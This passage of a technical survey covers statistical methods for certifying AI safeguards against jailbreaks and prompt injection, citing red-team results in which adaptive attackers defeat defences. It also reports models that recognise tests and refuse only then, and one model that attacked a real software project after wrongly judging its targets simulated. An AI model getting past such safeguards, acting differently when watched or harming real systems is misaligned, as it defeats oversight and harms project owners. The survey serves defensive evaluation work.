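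Three of the safeguards add instructions to the prompt, three retrain the model on known attacks, four filter inputs or outputs, and two use a hidden check that the attacker supposedly does not know about. The attackers were programs that use the model's gradients, programs trained by reinforcement learning, programs that search by revising earlier attempts, and people. All adjusted their attempts to the responses they got. Their success rates rose above 90% against most of the safeguards.

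Several of the safeguards protect AI agents against prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in material the agent reads. Nasr and colleagues compared one fixed attack with their search program on these safeguards, using 80 scenarios from a public benchmark. The next table gives some of the results.

| Safeguard | Model | Fixed attack | Search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |
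| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard (a filter) | Gemini-2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares its actions) | Gemini-2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | MetaSecAlign 70B | 4% | 99% |

The search program could make up to 800 queries per scenario, so the two attacks did not involve equal effort. But the first two rows closely resemble the two instances in the proof. An evaluator who had only the fixed attack could not have distinguished GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting from GPT-5 Mini without it. Of the 32 combinations of model and safeguard, counting "none" as a safeguard, 12 had a rate of 0% against the fixed attack but rates of 47% to 89% against the search program.

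More than 500 human attackers competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, people as a group succeeded in all 29 and the program in 20. This comparison favours the people, because many of them worked on each scenario while the program had a single run. Only one of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios did better than the program.

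### Limiting the claim to the list

An evaluator can respond to the proof by claiming only that every attack on a list succeeds in fewer than 5% of rounds. The threshold test can certify this claim, which assumes nothing about future attackers. But a deployer who relies on the claim for protection assumes that attackers will use the listed attacks or weaker ones.

The research organisation FAR.AI has published a standard that takes this limit into account. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) define a minimum level of resistance to widely available jailbreaks. They write that a model below this level certainly lacks state-of-the-art security, but that a model can reach it and still be insecure.

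A list covers more if its entries are procedures instead of fixed prompts. One column of the payoff matrix can stand for a search program with a budget of 800 queries, and the certificate then covers anyone who runs that program, whatever prompts it produces. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among their program's attempts, so such a list may go out of date more slowly than a list of prompts. But in nine of the 29 shared scenarios, the program found no successful attack but at least one person did, so an evaluator who had listed only the program would have missed those weaknesses.

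### Drawing attacks from a known source

If future attackers instead draw their attacks at random from a known source, such as a generator that combines published techniques, an evaluator who draws from the same source can make claims about attacks that nobody has tried. If 1% of attacks from that source break the defence, the evaluator needs 299 independent draws to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, by the clean-sheet formula.

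Those 299 draws only make it likely that the sample includes a breaking attack, and the evaluator must still test each attack drawn. If a breaking attack is one that succeeds in at least 5% of rounds, 59 rounds will expose it with 95% probability. Since the evaluator can miss it at either stage, keeping the total error at 5% takes 314 draws of 59 rounds each, or 18,526 rounds in total. If no attack succeeds in any round, the evaluator can conclude that breaking attacks make up less than 1% of the source.

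An evaluator can reach the same conclusion in fewer rounds by trying a new attack in every round. Each round then has a probability of at least 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of drawing a breaking attack and seeing it succeed, so 5,990 clean rounds are enough. However, the evaluator needs 5,990 different attacks, and a single success would not show whether that attack works half the time or once in a thousand rounds.

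*Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2015) studies this choice between trying more options and testing each one more often. In its model, each sample tests either an option already drawn or a new one drawn from a fixed distribution, called the reservoir. The aim is to find an option close to the best in the reservoir, which for a red team would be the strongest attack. The paper assumes that the share of options within ε of the best is roughly ε^β. Ignoring constants, one draw in ten comes within 0.1 of the best if β = 1, but only one in 10,000 if β = 4.

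After n samples, the distance from the best option can't be guaranteed to shrink faster than n^(−1/2) if β is below 2, or n^(−1/β) if β is 2 or more. Carpentier and Valko give a method that matches these rates up to logarithmic factors. Halving the distance takes about four times as many samples when β = 1 and 16 times as many when β = 4. The method draws on the order of √n options when β = 1 and n/ln n when β = 4. These growth rates can't be used to set a budget because they leave out factors that can be large. At δ = 0.05, one such factor in the upper bound for β below 2 is more than 7,000.

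Finding a strong attack also differs from certifying that none exists. If nothing is known about the reservoir, its best options can be arbitrarily rare. *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2023) therefore fixes a positive share η in advance and measures success against the top η of the reservoir. *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (2018) seeks an option in the top share α with probability at least 1 − δ. Without an assumption like Carpentier and Valko's, an evaluator can bound how common strong attacks are in the reservoir, but not how strong the strongest one is.

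Timm and colleagues tested four models in roughly this way. They combined 67 known techniques into a source of more than 10⁸ attacks and drew 1,000 at random. An experienced red-teamer also built 500 attacks from the same techniques. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random draws | In 500 chosen by an expert |
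|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

For the last two models, the random draws rule out a share of universal jailbreaks above 0.3%. A source of 10⁸ attacks could still contain almost 300,000 of them. The limit also applies only to attackers who draw at random, as the evaluator did. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacks the expert chose worked about 26 times as often as random ones.

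An attacker could also concentrate on one part of the source. The random draws were spread evenly over 23 core strategies, with about 43 draws for each. Suppose 5% of the attacks built on one strategy worked and no others did. Working attacks would then make up only 0.2% of the source, and the test would miss them all with probability 11%. An attacker who used only that strategy would need about 20 draws on average to find one that worked.

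The standard for counting a jailbreak was also high. The automatic judges missed 23.6% of the successes that human labellers identified. If that rate held for every attack, an attack would have to succeed about 98% of the time to be measured at 75%. The zeros therefore do not rule out attacks that succeed somewhat less often.

Finally, Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, the kind Nasr and colleagues used, because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives an example of how much the source of attacks can matter. Participants in a bounty programme attacked one experimental system and found no jailbreak that answered all the target questions in nearly full detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks of that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

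### Letting one attack inform another

Rounds on one attack can also provide evidence about others if the evaluator knows how their success rates are related. That evidence then applies to any attack a future attacker chooses for which the relation holds, including attacks nobody has tried.

One possible relation is smoothness. Suppose two numerical features describe every attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and changing both by at most r changes the success rate by at most 0.5r. With a 10-by-10 grid of tested attacks, every possible attack is within 0.05 of a tested one on both scales. If any attack had a success rate above 5%, the nearest tested attack would succeed in more than 2.5% of rounds. Ruling that out takes 119 clean rounds per tested attack, so 11,900 clean rounds would rule out a success rate above 5% for all of the infinitely many possible attacks. With six features instead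 of two, the grid has a million points and the test needs 119 million rounds.

Smoothness is doubtful for language models. Nasr and colleagues warn that small changes in wording can cause large, unpredictable changes in behaviour. Angell and colleagues produced such a change by rewording a request to Phi-4.

Another possibility is that each technique contributes a fixed amount to an attack's success, on some suitable scale. Estimating 67 contributions would then be enough to predict the success of every attack in Timm and colleagues' source. Some of their results support a pattern of this kind. The techniques the expert favoured most also raised success rates in the random draws. Across the ten pairings of a field with one of the two vulnerable models, the expert's success rates and those of the random draws had a rank correlation of 0.93. But the effects of some techniques differed between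 models and fields. The original proof would also apply again if a 68th technique were added, because two instances can agree on all 67 contributions and differ on the new one.

The design of a safeguard can provide a firmer relation. Some agents fix their sequence of actions before reading any untrusted material, so instructions planted there cannot change the sequence. Nasr and colleagues did not test such safeguards because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. This guarantee covers planted instructions that nobody has written yet, and engineers can check it by examining the system instead of running attack rounds. It assumes that attackers can't influence the sequence in another way. Nasr and colleagues add that these safeguards suit only a limited set of tasks and make agents noticeably less useful.

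### Hours of search

Testers often report how long experts took to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the first took 10 minutes to break and the second took more than 7 hours. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The time also varies with the type of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the institute's work, gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

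Anthropic's researchers report longer searches in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes four successive systems for protecting Claude models.

| System | Universal jailbreaks found by the red-teamers |
|---|---|
| Previous generation | Four, after 27 hours on average |
| Classifier that reads requests and responses together | One, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version | None in nearly full detail |
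| Final system | None in more than 1,700 hours of combined work |

These times are hard to compare with the institute's because "universal" has no common definition. The institute looks for answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The 27-hour and 100-hour jailbreaks had to get the model to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Anthropic acknowledged in a 2026 proposal for grading jailbreaks that there was no agreed framework for describing their severity.

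Hours of search measure how hard it is to find an attack, while rounds of a fixed attack measure how often it works once someone has found it. Suppose an expert needs 100 hours to find an attack that then succeeds in 90% of rounds. Before the discovery, the defence could pass a threshold test on every listed attack, but the same defence fails once the new attack is added to the list.

The number of hours also depends on what other people have already found. The institute's tester took 10 minutes when they could find and apply a publicly known weakness, and 7 hours when they had to develop a new jailbreak. If someone published that jailbreak, the next attacker might need only minutes.

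How two defences compare can depend on whether attack effort is measured in queries or hours. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the two-stage version and the earlier classifier had almost the same number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, but red-teamers needed less time on average to find one in the two-stage version.

If every hour of search had the same chance of success, the 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak would rule out, at δ = 0.05, an average search time below about 570 hours. But people learn as they search, so their chance of success in a given hour depends on how long they have already searched. If 170 people had spent ten hours each, the total would also be 1,700 hours, but nobody would have reached the 100th hour, when a red-teamer broke the earlier system.

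The theory can account for search time if the evaluator, like Kaur, counts a whole independent campaign as one round. A campaign might be 100 hours of work by a new expert. The success rate is then the probability that such a campaign finds a universal jailbreak. Excluding a rate of 5% would take 59 unsuccessful campaigns, or 5,900 expert hours, which is more than three times the combined effort on the final system. The result would still apply only to attackers who resemble those experts and stop after 100 hours.

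## Outcomes that are not independent draws around a fixed rate

Counting a whole campaign as one round also helps with the attacks on the list. The formulas so far assume fixed success rates and independent rounds. An attacker who reads one reply before writing the next message breaks both assumptions. A patch in the middle of a test breaks the assumption of fixed success rates.

### Attackers that learn from each reply

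*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much this learning matters. In each of its 21 scenarios, an AI agent does a routine job, such as sorting support tickets or reviewing code, while another language model controls part of its input and tries to make it break a rule. Each campaign allowed up to 15 attempts and ended at the first success. The attacker kept its earlier messages, the agent's replies and feedback from the scoring program, but the agent started a new session for every attempt. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender. The researchers ran five campaigns for every combination of scenario, attacker and defender, for a total of 945.

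The first attempt succeeded in 0–1% of campaigns, depending on the defender. Within 15 attempts, the attackers succeeded in 7.9% of campaigns against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. Jain and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract gives a slightly higher range of 8.3–19.0%.

An attacker would succeed more often with fifteen attempts than with one even without learning, but the chance of success per attempt also rose, from 0.3% on the first attempt to about 1.7% on the second and third. It then fell to about 0.7%, probably because the scenarios still unbroken were the harder ones. A separate experiment on three scenarios isolated the effect of memory by giving all attackers 15 attempts. Those who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 campaigns, while those who could not won none of 36.

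Such an attacker has no single success rate p to put into the formulas, because its chance of success depends on what it has already seen. In an extreme case, the first message always fails but reveals enough for the second to succeed every time. An evaluator who tested only first messages would then record no successful attacks, however many rounds they ran.

Replaying recorded successful campaigns as fixed attacks does not solve the problem. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of messages three times against each defender. The sequences worked in 67% of trials against the defender they had originally beaten, but in only 12% against the other two. Replays can therefore help to check, imperfectly, whether an old weakness remains, but they provide much less information about a different defence.

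### What it costs to count a campaign as one sample

Kaur's rule makes the outcomes of different campaigns independent again by starting each campaign from scratch and counting it as one sample. Whatever the attacker learns during a campaign then affects only that campaign's outcome.

Treating each campaign as one sample removes the assumption that attempts within a campaign are independent, and a clean-sheet test then needs almost no extra attempts. Suppose the evaluator accepts a 10% chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. At δ = 0.05, a clean sheet would take about 430 attempts if they were independent, and it takes 29 campaigns, or 435 attempts, if each campaign is a sample. The totals are close because the clean-sheet rule already treats an attacker's attempts as one large trial.

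The evaluator has to run the attempts within a campaign in order, whereas independent attempts can all run at once. A test of 15-attempt campaigns also doesn't bound the success rate of an attacker who makes 100 attempts, because that attacker may learn more. In the experiments, the share of successful campaigns was still rising at the 15th attempt.

Ruling out a lower success rate takes a longer test. A campaign took 6.6 minutes on average, and one that runs to the full 15 attempts takes about 7.1. Ruling out a 5% success rate per campaign needs 59 clean campaigns, or about 7 hours if run consecutively. Ruling out 1% needs 299 campaigns and about 35 hours. Each defender in the study faced 63 combinations of scenario and attacker, so ruling out a 5% rate for all of them would take 3,717 campaigns, about 56,000 attempts and 440 hours. The study ran five campaigns per combination, and five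 clean campaigns rule out only success rates above 45%. Jain and colleagues warn against reading the zeros in small cells as guarantees.

Failing a defence still takes few campaigns. In one scenario, the attacker forges corrected review scores to get a rejected paper accepted. Opus, as the attacker, succeeded against Gemini in 47 of 60 campaigns. At that rate and a threshold of 5%, the lower bound for failing the defence is between one and two campaigns.

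Comparing two good defences takes the most campaigns. The Opus attacker won 15 of 105 campaigns against Opus and 16 of 105 against GPT-5.4. If those were the true rates, telling the two defences apart at δ = 0.05 would take at least about 29,000 campaigns, or more than 3,000 hours.

### Prompts built from the same template

Rounds can also depend on each other when nobody is learning. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a defence that fails on one variant is then more likely to fail on the others. Kaur describes the usual correction, the design effect,

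1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 299 rounds give about as much information as 157 independent ones.

The design effect is an approximation for variances, however, and Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly, for example by letting each template's failure rate follow a Beta distribution. This considerably changes the number of rounds without a failure needed to certify a 1% failure rate.

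| Variants per template | Clean rounds by the design effect | Clean rounds by the Beta model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 10 | 568 | 430 |
| 25 | 1,017 | 625 |

Either way, an evaluator who can write new templates should prefer them to further variants of old ones.

Sampling several responses to one prompt creates the same dependence. In an example Kaur takes from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, and the failure rate per response, which is what a user faces, was between 0.2% and 1.2%.

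### Defences that change during the test

A small change to a defence can change some attack success rates a lot and leave others unchanged. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. Across six scenarios, successful campaigns fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. Successes with forged review scores fell from 13 in 45 campaigns to none. When the attacker tried to extract another user's password, 18 of 45 campaigns succeeded both before and after the change.

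A test with no successes still bounds the average success rate when the rate changes between rounds. If the success rate in round t is p_t, the probability of n rounds without a success is the product of the factors (1 − p_t), which is at most (1 − p̄)ⁿ, where p̄ is the average rate over the test. So 299 rounds without a success still rule out an *average* rate of 1%.

But a deployer needs the current rate. Suppose an attack never succeeds in the first 200 rounds, and then an update raises its success rate to 3%. The remaining 99 rounds will all be clean with probability 0.97^99, or about 5%. The full record of 299 clean rounds therefore excludes only rates above 3% for the new version, the same as the last 99 rounds would alone. The safest fix is to freeze the defence during the test and restart the count after every change.

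Choosing the best of several changing defences is harder. *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find the option with the highest total reward over n rounds. An adversary fixes all the rewards before the test, and they may change arbitrarily from round to round. The paper was first published in 2018 and has since been updated with machine-checked proofs.

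Methods that eliminate options early can fail badly when a defence's success rate changes over time. Suppose defence A always holds with probability 0.90, while defence B holds with probability 0.70 for the first 200 of 1,000 rounds and, after a patch, 0.98 for the rest. B is better on average, at 0.924, and much better by the end, but an elimination method might drop it before the patch.

The simple alternative is to pick a defence at random in every round, with equal probabilities, and recommend the one with the highest estimated total. For K options, the probability of error is at most

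K × exp(−3n/(28H)), where H = K/Δ²

and Δ is the difference in average reward between the best option and the second best. For three defences, a difference of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this guarantee needs about 11,500 rounds. A matching lower bound, proved for at least 4,096 options, shows that no method can do much better than uniform sampling against the worst sequences.

The proof of the lower bound divides the test into two halves. In the first half, some inferior option gets at most about an equal share of the rounds. In the second half, the adversary brings that option almost level with the leader, so a small difference in the first half decides which of the two is best. The evaluator observed the option too few times in the first half to tell which one is best.

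Instance-dependent sampling therefore loses most of its advantage. Suppose one of 30 defences holds with probability 0.90, one with 0.80 and the other 28 with 0.40. With fixed rates, the usual measure of difficulty for a fixed budget is the largest value of k/Δ_k² over k ≥ 2, where Δ_k is the gap between the best option and the kth-best. In this example it is 2/0.1² = 200. With changing rates it is 30/0.1² = 3,000, because the evaluator has to keep testing the 28 poor defences in case they improve. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that no method can always achieve the best error rates in both settings. They also give a method that comes within logarithmic factors of the best error rate possible for a method that must withstand changes.

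This guarantee applies to a fixed number of rounds. It does not hold under a rule that stops the test early, because the remaining rounds could reverse the ranking. It also does not hold if the developer patches flaws as the test finds them, because the rates then depend on the evaluator's choices. Developers should therefore hold their patches until the test is over.

Relations between defences can recover some of the lost savings. In *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Non-Stationary Linear Bandits*, Maynard-Zhang, Jamieson and colleagues (2026) describe each option by numerical features whose effects add up but may change over time. They prove that an evaluator needs accurate comparisons only between "adjacent" options. If the options are the 128 on/off combinations of seven safeguards, adjacent combinations differ in one safeguard, and a combination that beats its seven neighbours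 is the best of all.

Testing random combinations of the seven safeguards gives information about all of them in every round. By the paper's measure, the difficulty is 4/Δ², compared with 256/Δ² if the 128 possible combinations are treated as unrelated options. The lower figure holds only if the safeguards' effects are additive, which is a strong assumption. For example, a second filter that blocks the same attacks as the first adds little protection.

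### Judges that miss successes or raise false alarms

In terms of the judge's miss rate g (real successes labelled as failures) and false-alarm rate f (failures labelled as successes), the earlier formula for the expected observed rate of an attack with true success rate p becomes

p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f.

When judges miss some successful attacks, a run with no recorded successes is weaker evidence. With a threshold of 0.01, g = 0.3 and f = 0, an attack exactly at the threshold has an observed rate of 0.007, so the number of rounds required without a recorded success rises from 299 to 427. With the 23.6% miss rate that Timm and colleagues measured for their judges, it would be 391. An evaluator with a reliable upper limit on g can compensate by running about 1/(1 − g) times as many rounds.

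False alarms make a run with no recorded attack successes harder to obtain, but no less trustworthy. With f = 0.01 and g = 0, even a perfect defence has an observed rate of 0.01, which is the threshold. It would complete 299 rounds with no recorded successes only 5% of the time.

An evaluator who knows that the false-alarm rate f is exactly 0.01 could compare the observed rate with 0.0199, the rate that a true attack success rate of 0.01 would produce. For a perfect defence, this raises the lower bound from about 264 rounds to about 860. If f is uncertain, extra rounds may not help, because a perfect defence with a false-alarm rate of 0.0199 produces the same observed rate as a defence with a true attack success rate of 0.01 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01.

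A repair that takes less work is to have people check every response that the judge flags. For the perfect defence, that means reading about three responses out of 299. Finding responses that the judge should have flagged but didn't would mean reading the other 296 as well.

Testing the judge on a sample of confirmed successful attacks gives an upper bound on its miss rate, g. If it misses at most 4 of 30, g is below 0.3 with 95% confidence. But a good defence yields few successes or none, so the sample usually has to come from another model, and the judge may not be equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target system and attack method. They cite two judges that frequently mislabelled a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake on other models.

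Jain and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. Their original scoring rules applied mainly to specific parts of each response. A wider check searched the whole response for forbidden content, even in quotations and refusals. The next table compares the two checks on the same 315 campaigns against each defender.

| Defender | Successes, original check | Successes, wider check |
|---|---|---|
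| Opus 4.6 | 25 (7.9%) | 48 (15.2%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 (9.5%) | 34 (10.8%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 (16.8%) | 70 (22.2%) |

Opus has the lowest attack success rate by the original check, but GPT-5.4 has the lowest by the wider one. If the wider check were always right, the original would have missed 48% of successes against Opus and only 12% against GPT-5.4. In one scenario, the original check counted 0 successes out of 15 against Opus, and the wider check counted 11. However, the wider check can overcount, because it also counts responses that repeat forbidden text the attacker supplied.

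If the judge raises a false alarm on 1% of attempts, a perfect defence would appear to fail in 14% of 15-attempt campaigns. A false alarm also ends the campaign, so nobody learns whether a real success would have followed. Thirteen of the 945 campaigns ended on events that the final scoring rules did not count as successes. The overall success rate lies between 11.4% and 12.8%, depending on how those campaigns would have continued.

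Finally, a judge can apply its rules correctly to a case that was never harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities in a published benchmark. Complying would have clearly violated the provider's policy in one case, been borderline in seven, and been clearly allowed in two.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model detects that it is being tested in a share s of the rounds and always refuses in those, the observed attack success rate is multiplied by 1 − s. A judge that misses a share s of successful attacks has the same effect. If the model detects every test, the evaluator cannot measure the success rate in deployment, however many rounds they run. More realistic tests can lower s, but the evaluator rarely knows its value.

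Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examined why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test. In the accompanying technical report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in replications the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They also found that it often attacked even where it said, when asked, that real people would be harmed.

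### Players who see different things

In a campaign, both sides choose repeatedly and see different information, whereas the payoff matrix assumes that each side chooses once. The attacker sees replies, the defender may see only the current message, and the judge may see only part of the output. Jain and colleagues also gave their attackers feedback from the scoring program, which a real attacker would not have.

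They tested how much the defender's memory matters, with Opus as the attacker and 54 campaigns in each condition. The attacker's instructions assumed either that each attempt would start a new session or that one conversation would continue.

| Attacker's instructions assume | Defender starts fresh | Defender remembers |
|---|---|---|
| A new session each time | 57.4% | 31.5% |
| One continuing conversation | 3.7% | 14.8% |

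An evaluator who misinformed the attacker about a defender without memory would have measured a success rate of 3.7% instead of 57.4%. Memory helps the defender against the stronger set of instructions, but an attacker can remove that advantage by opening new sessions, if the system allows it. A certificate for a defence with memory therefore holds only if the deployer can link an attacker's sessions.

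In theory, a larger payoff matrix can include all this, with one column for every complete plan of what to do after each possible reply, but it soon becomes unmanageable. An attacker with ten possible messages and two possible replies to each has ten million plans for just three attempts. The practical fix is again to use one column for each attack program, but also to specify what the program stores, what feedback it gets and what information it has about the defence.

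### Refusals that cost only the defender

Refusing a harmless request hurts the deployer without helping the attacker, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Suppose defence i refuses a share rᵢ of harmless requests, and let c be the harm from one such refusal relative to that from a successful attack, adjusted for how often harmless requests and attacks arrive. The defender's payoff is then Aᵢⱼ − c rᵢ, where Aᵢⱼ is the probability that defence i holds against attack j. The attacker's payoff is still −Aᵢⱼ.

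This departure is easy to repair. The refusal penalty c rᵢ depends only on the defence, so adding it to the attacker's payoff leaves all the attacker's best replies unchanged and makes the game zero-sum again. The evaluator can subtract c rᵢ from each row i and use the methods described earlier. Penalties on the attacker, such as for the computing an attack needs, can be handled the same way by adjusting each column.

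With the refusal rates that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured (26% for the guard model and 39% for the priming prompt) and c = 0.5, the best mixture still uses the priming prompt 19% of the time. It improves on the guard model alone by only 0.010, compared with 0.023 when refusals carry no penalty. Above c = 0.92, the guard model alone is best. If 100 harmless requests arrive for every attack, c reaches 0.92 when a wrongful refusal is about a hundredth as bad as a successful attack. A model that refuses everything does worse than the guard model when c is above 0.26.

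Defences that refuse more do not always protect better. Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which teams wrote defences around the same language model. Across 21 defences, the attack success rate had almost no correlation (0.09) with the share of harmless tasks completed. One defence had an attack success rate of 8.5% and completed 97.8% of harmless tasks at the first try, while another had an attack success rate of 18.3% and completed 70.8%. The comparison is rough because the harmless tasks used different scenarios from the attacks and may have been run on earlier versions of the defences.

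The repair stops working when the two sides value the same outcome differently. An attacker may want publicity from a leak that hardly harms the deployer, or may provoke refusals to make the service useless. The game may then have several equilibria with different payoffs, and so no single value to estimate. A threshold test of every listed attack is unaffected, because it measures how often each attack succeeds and does not depend on the attacker's motives.
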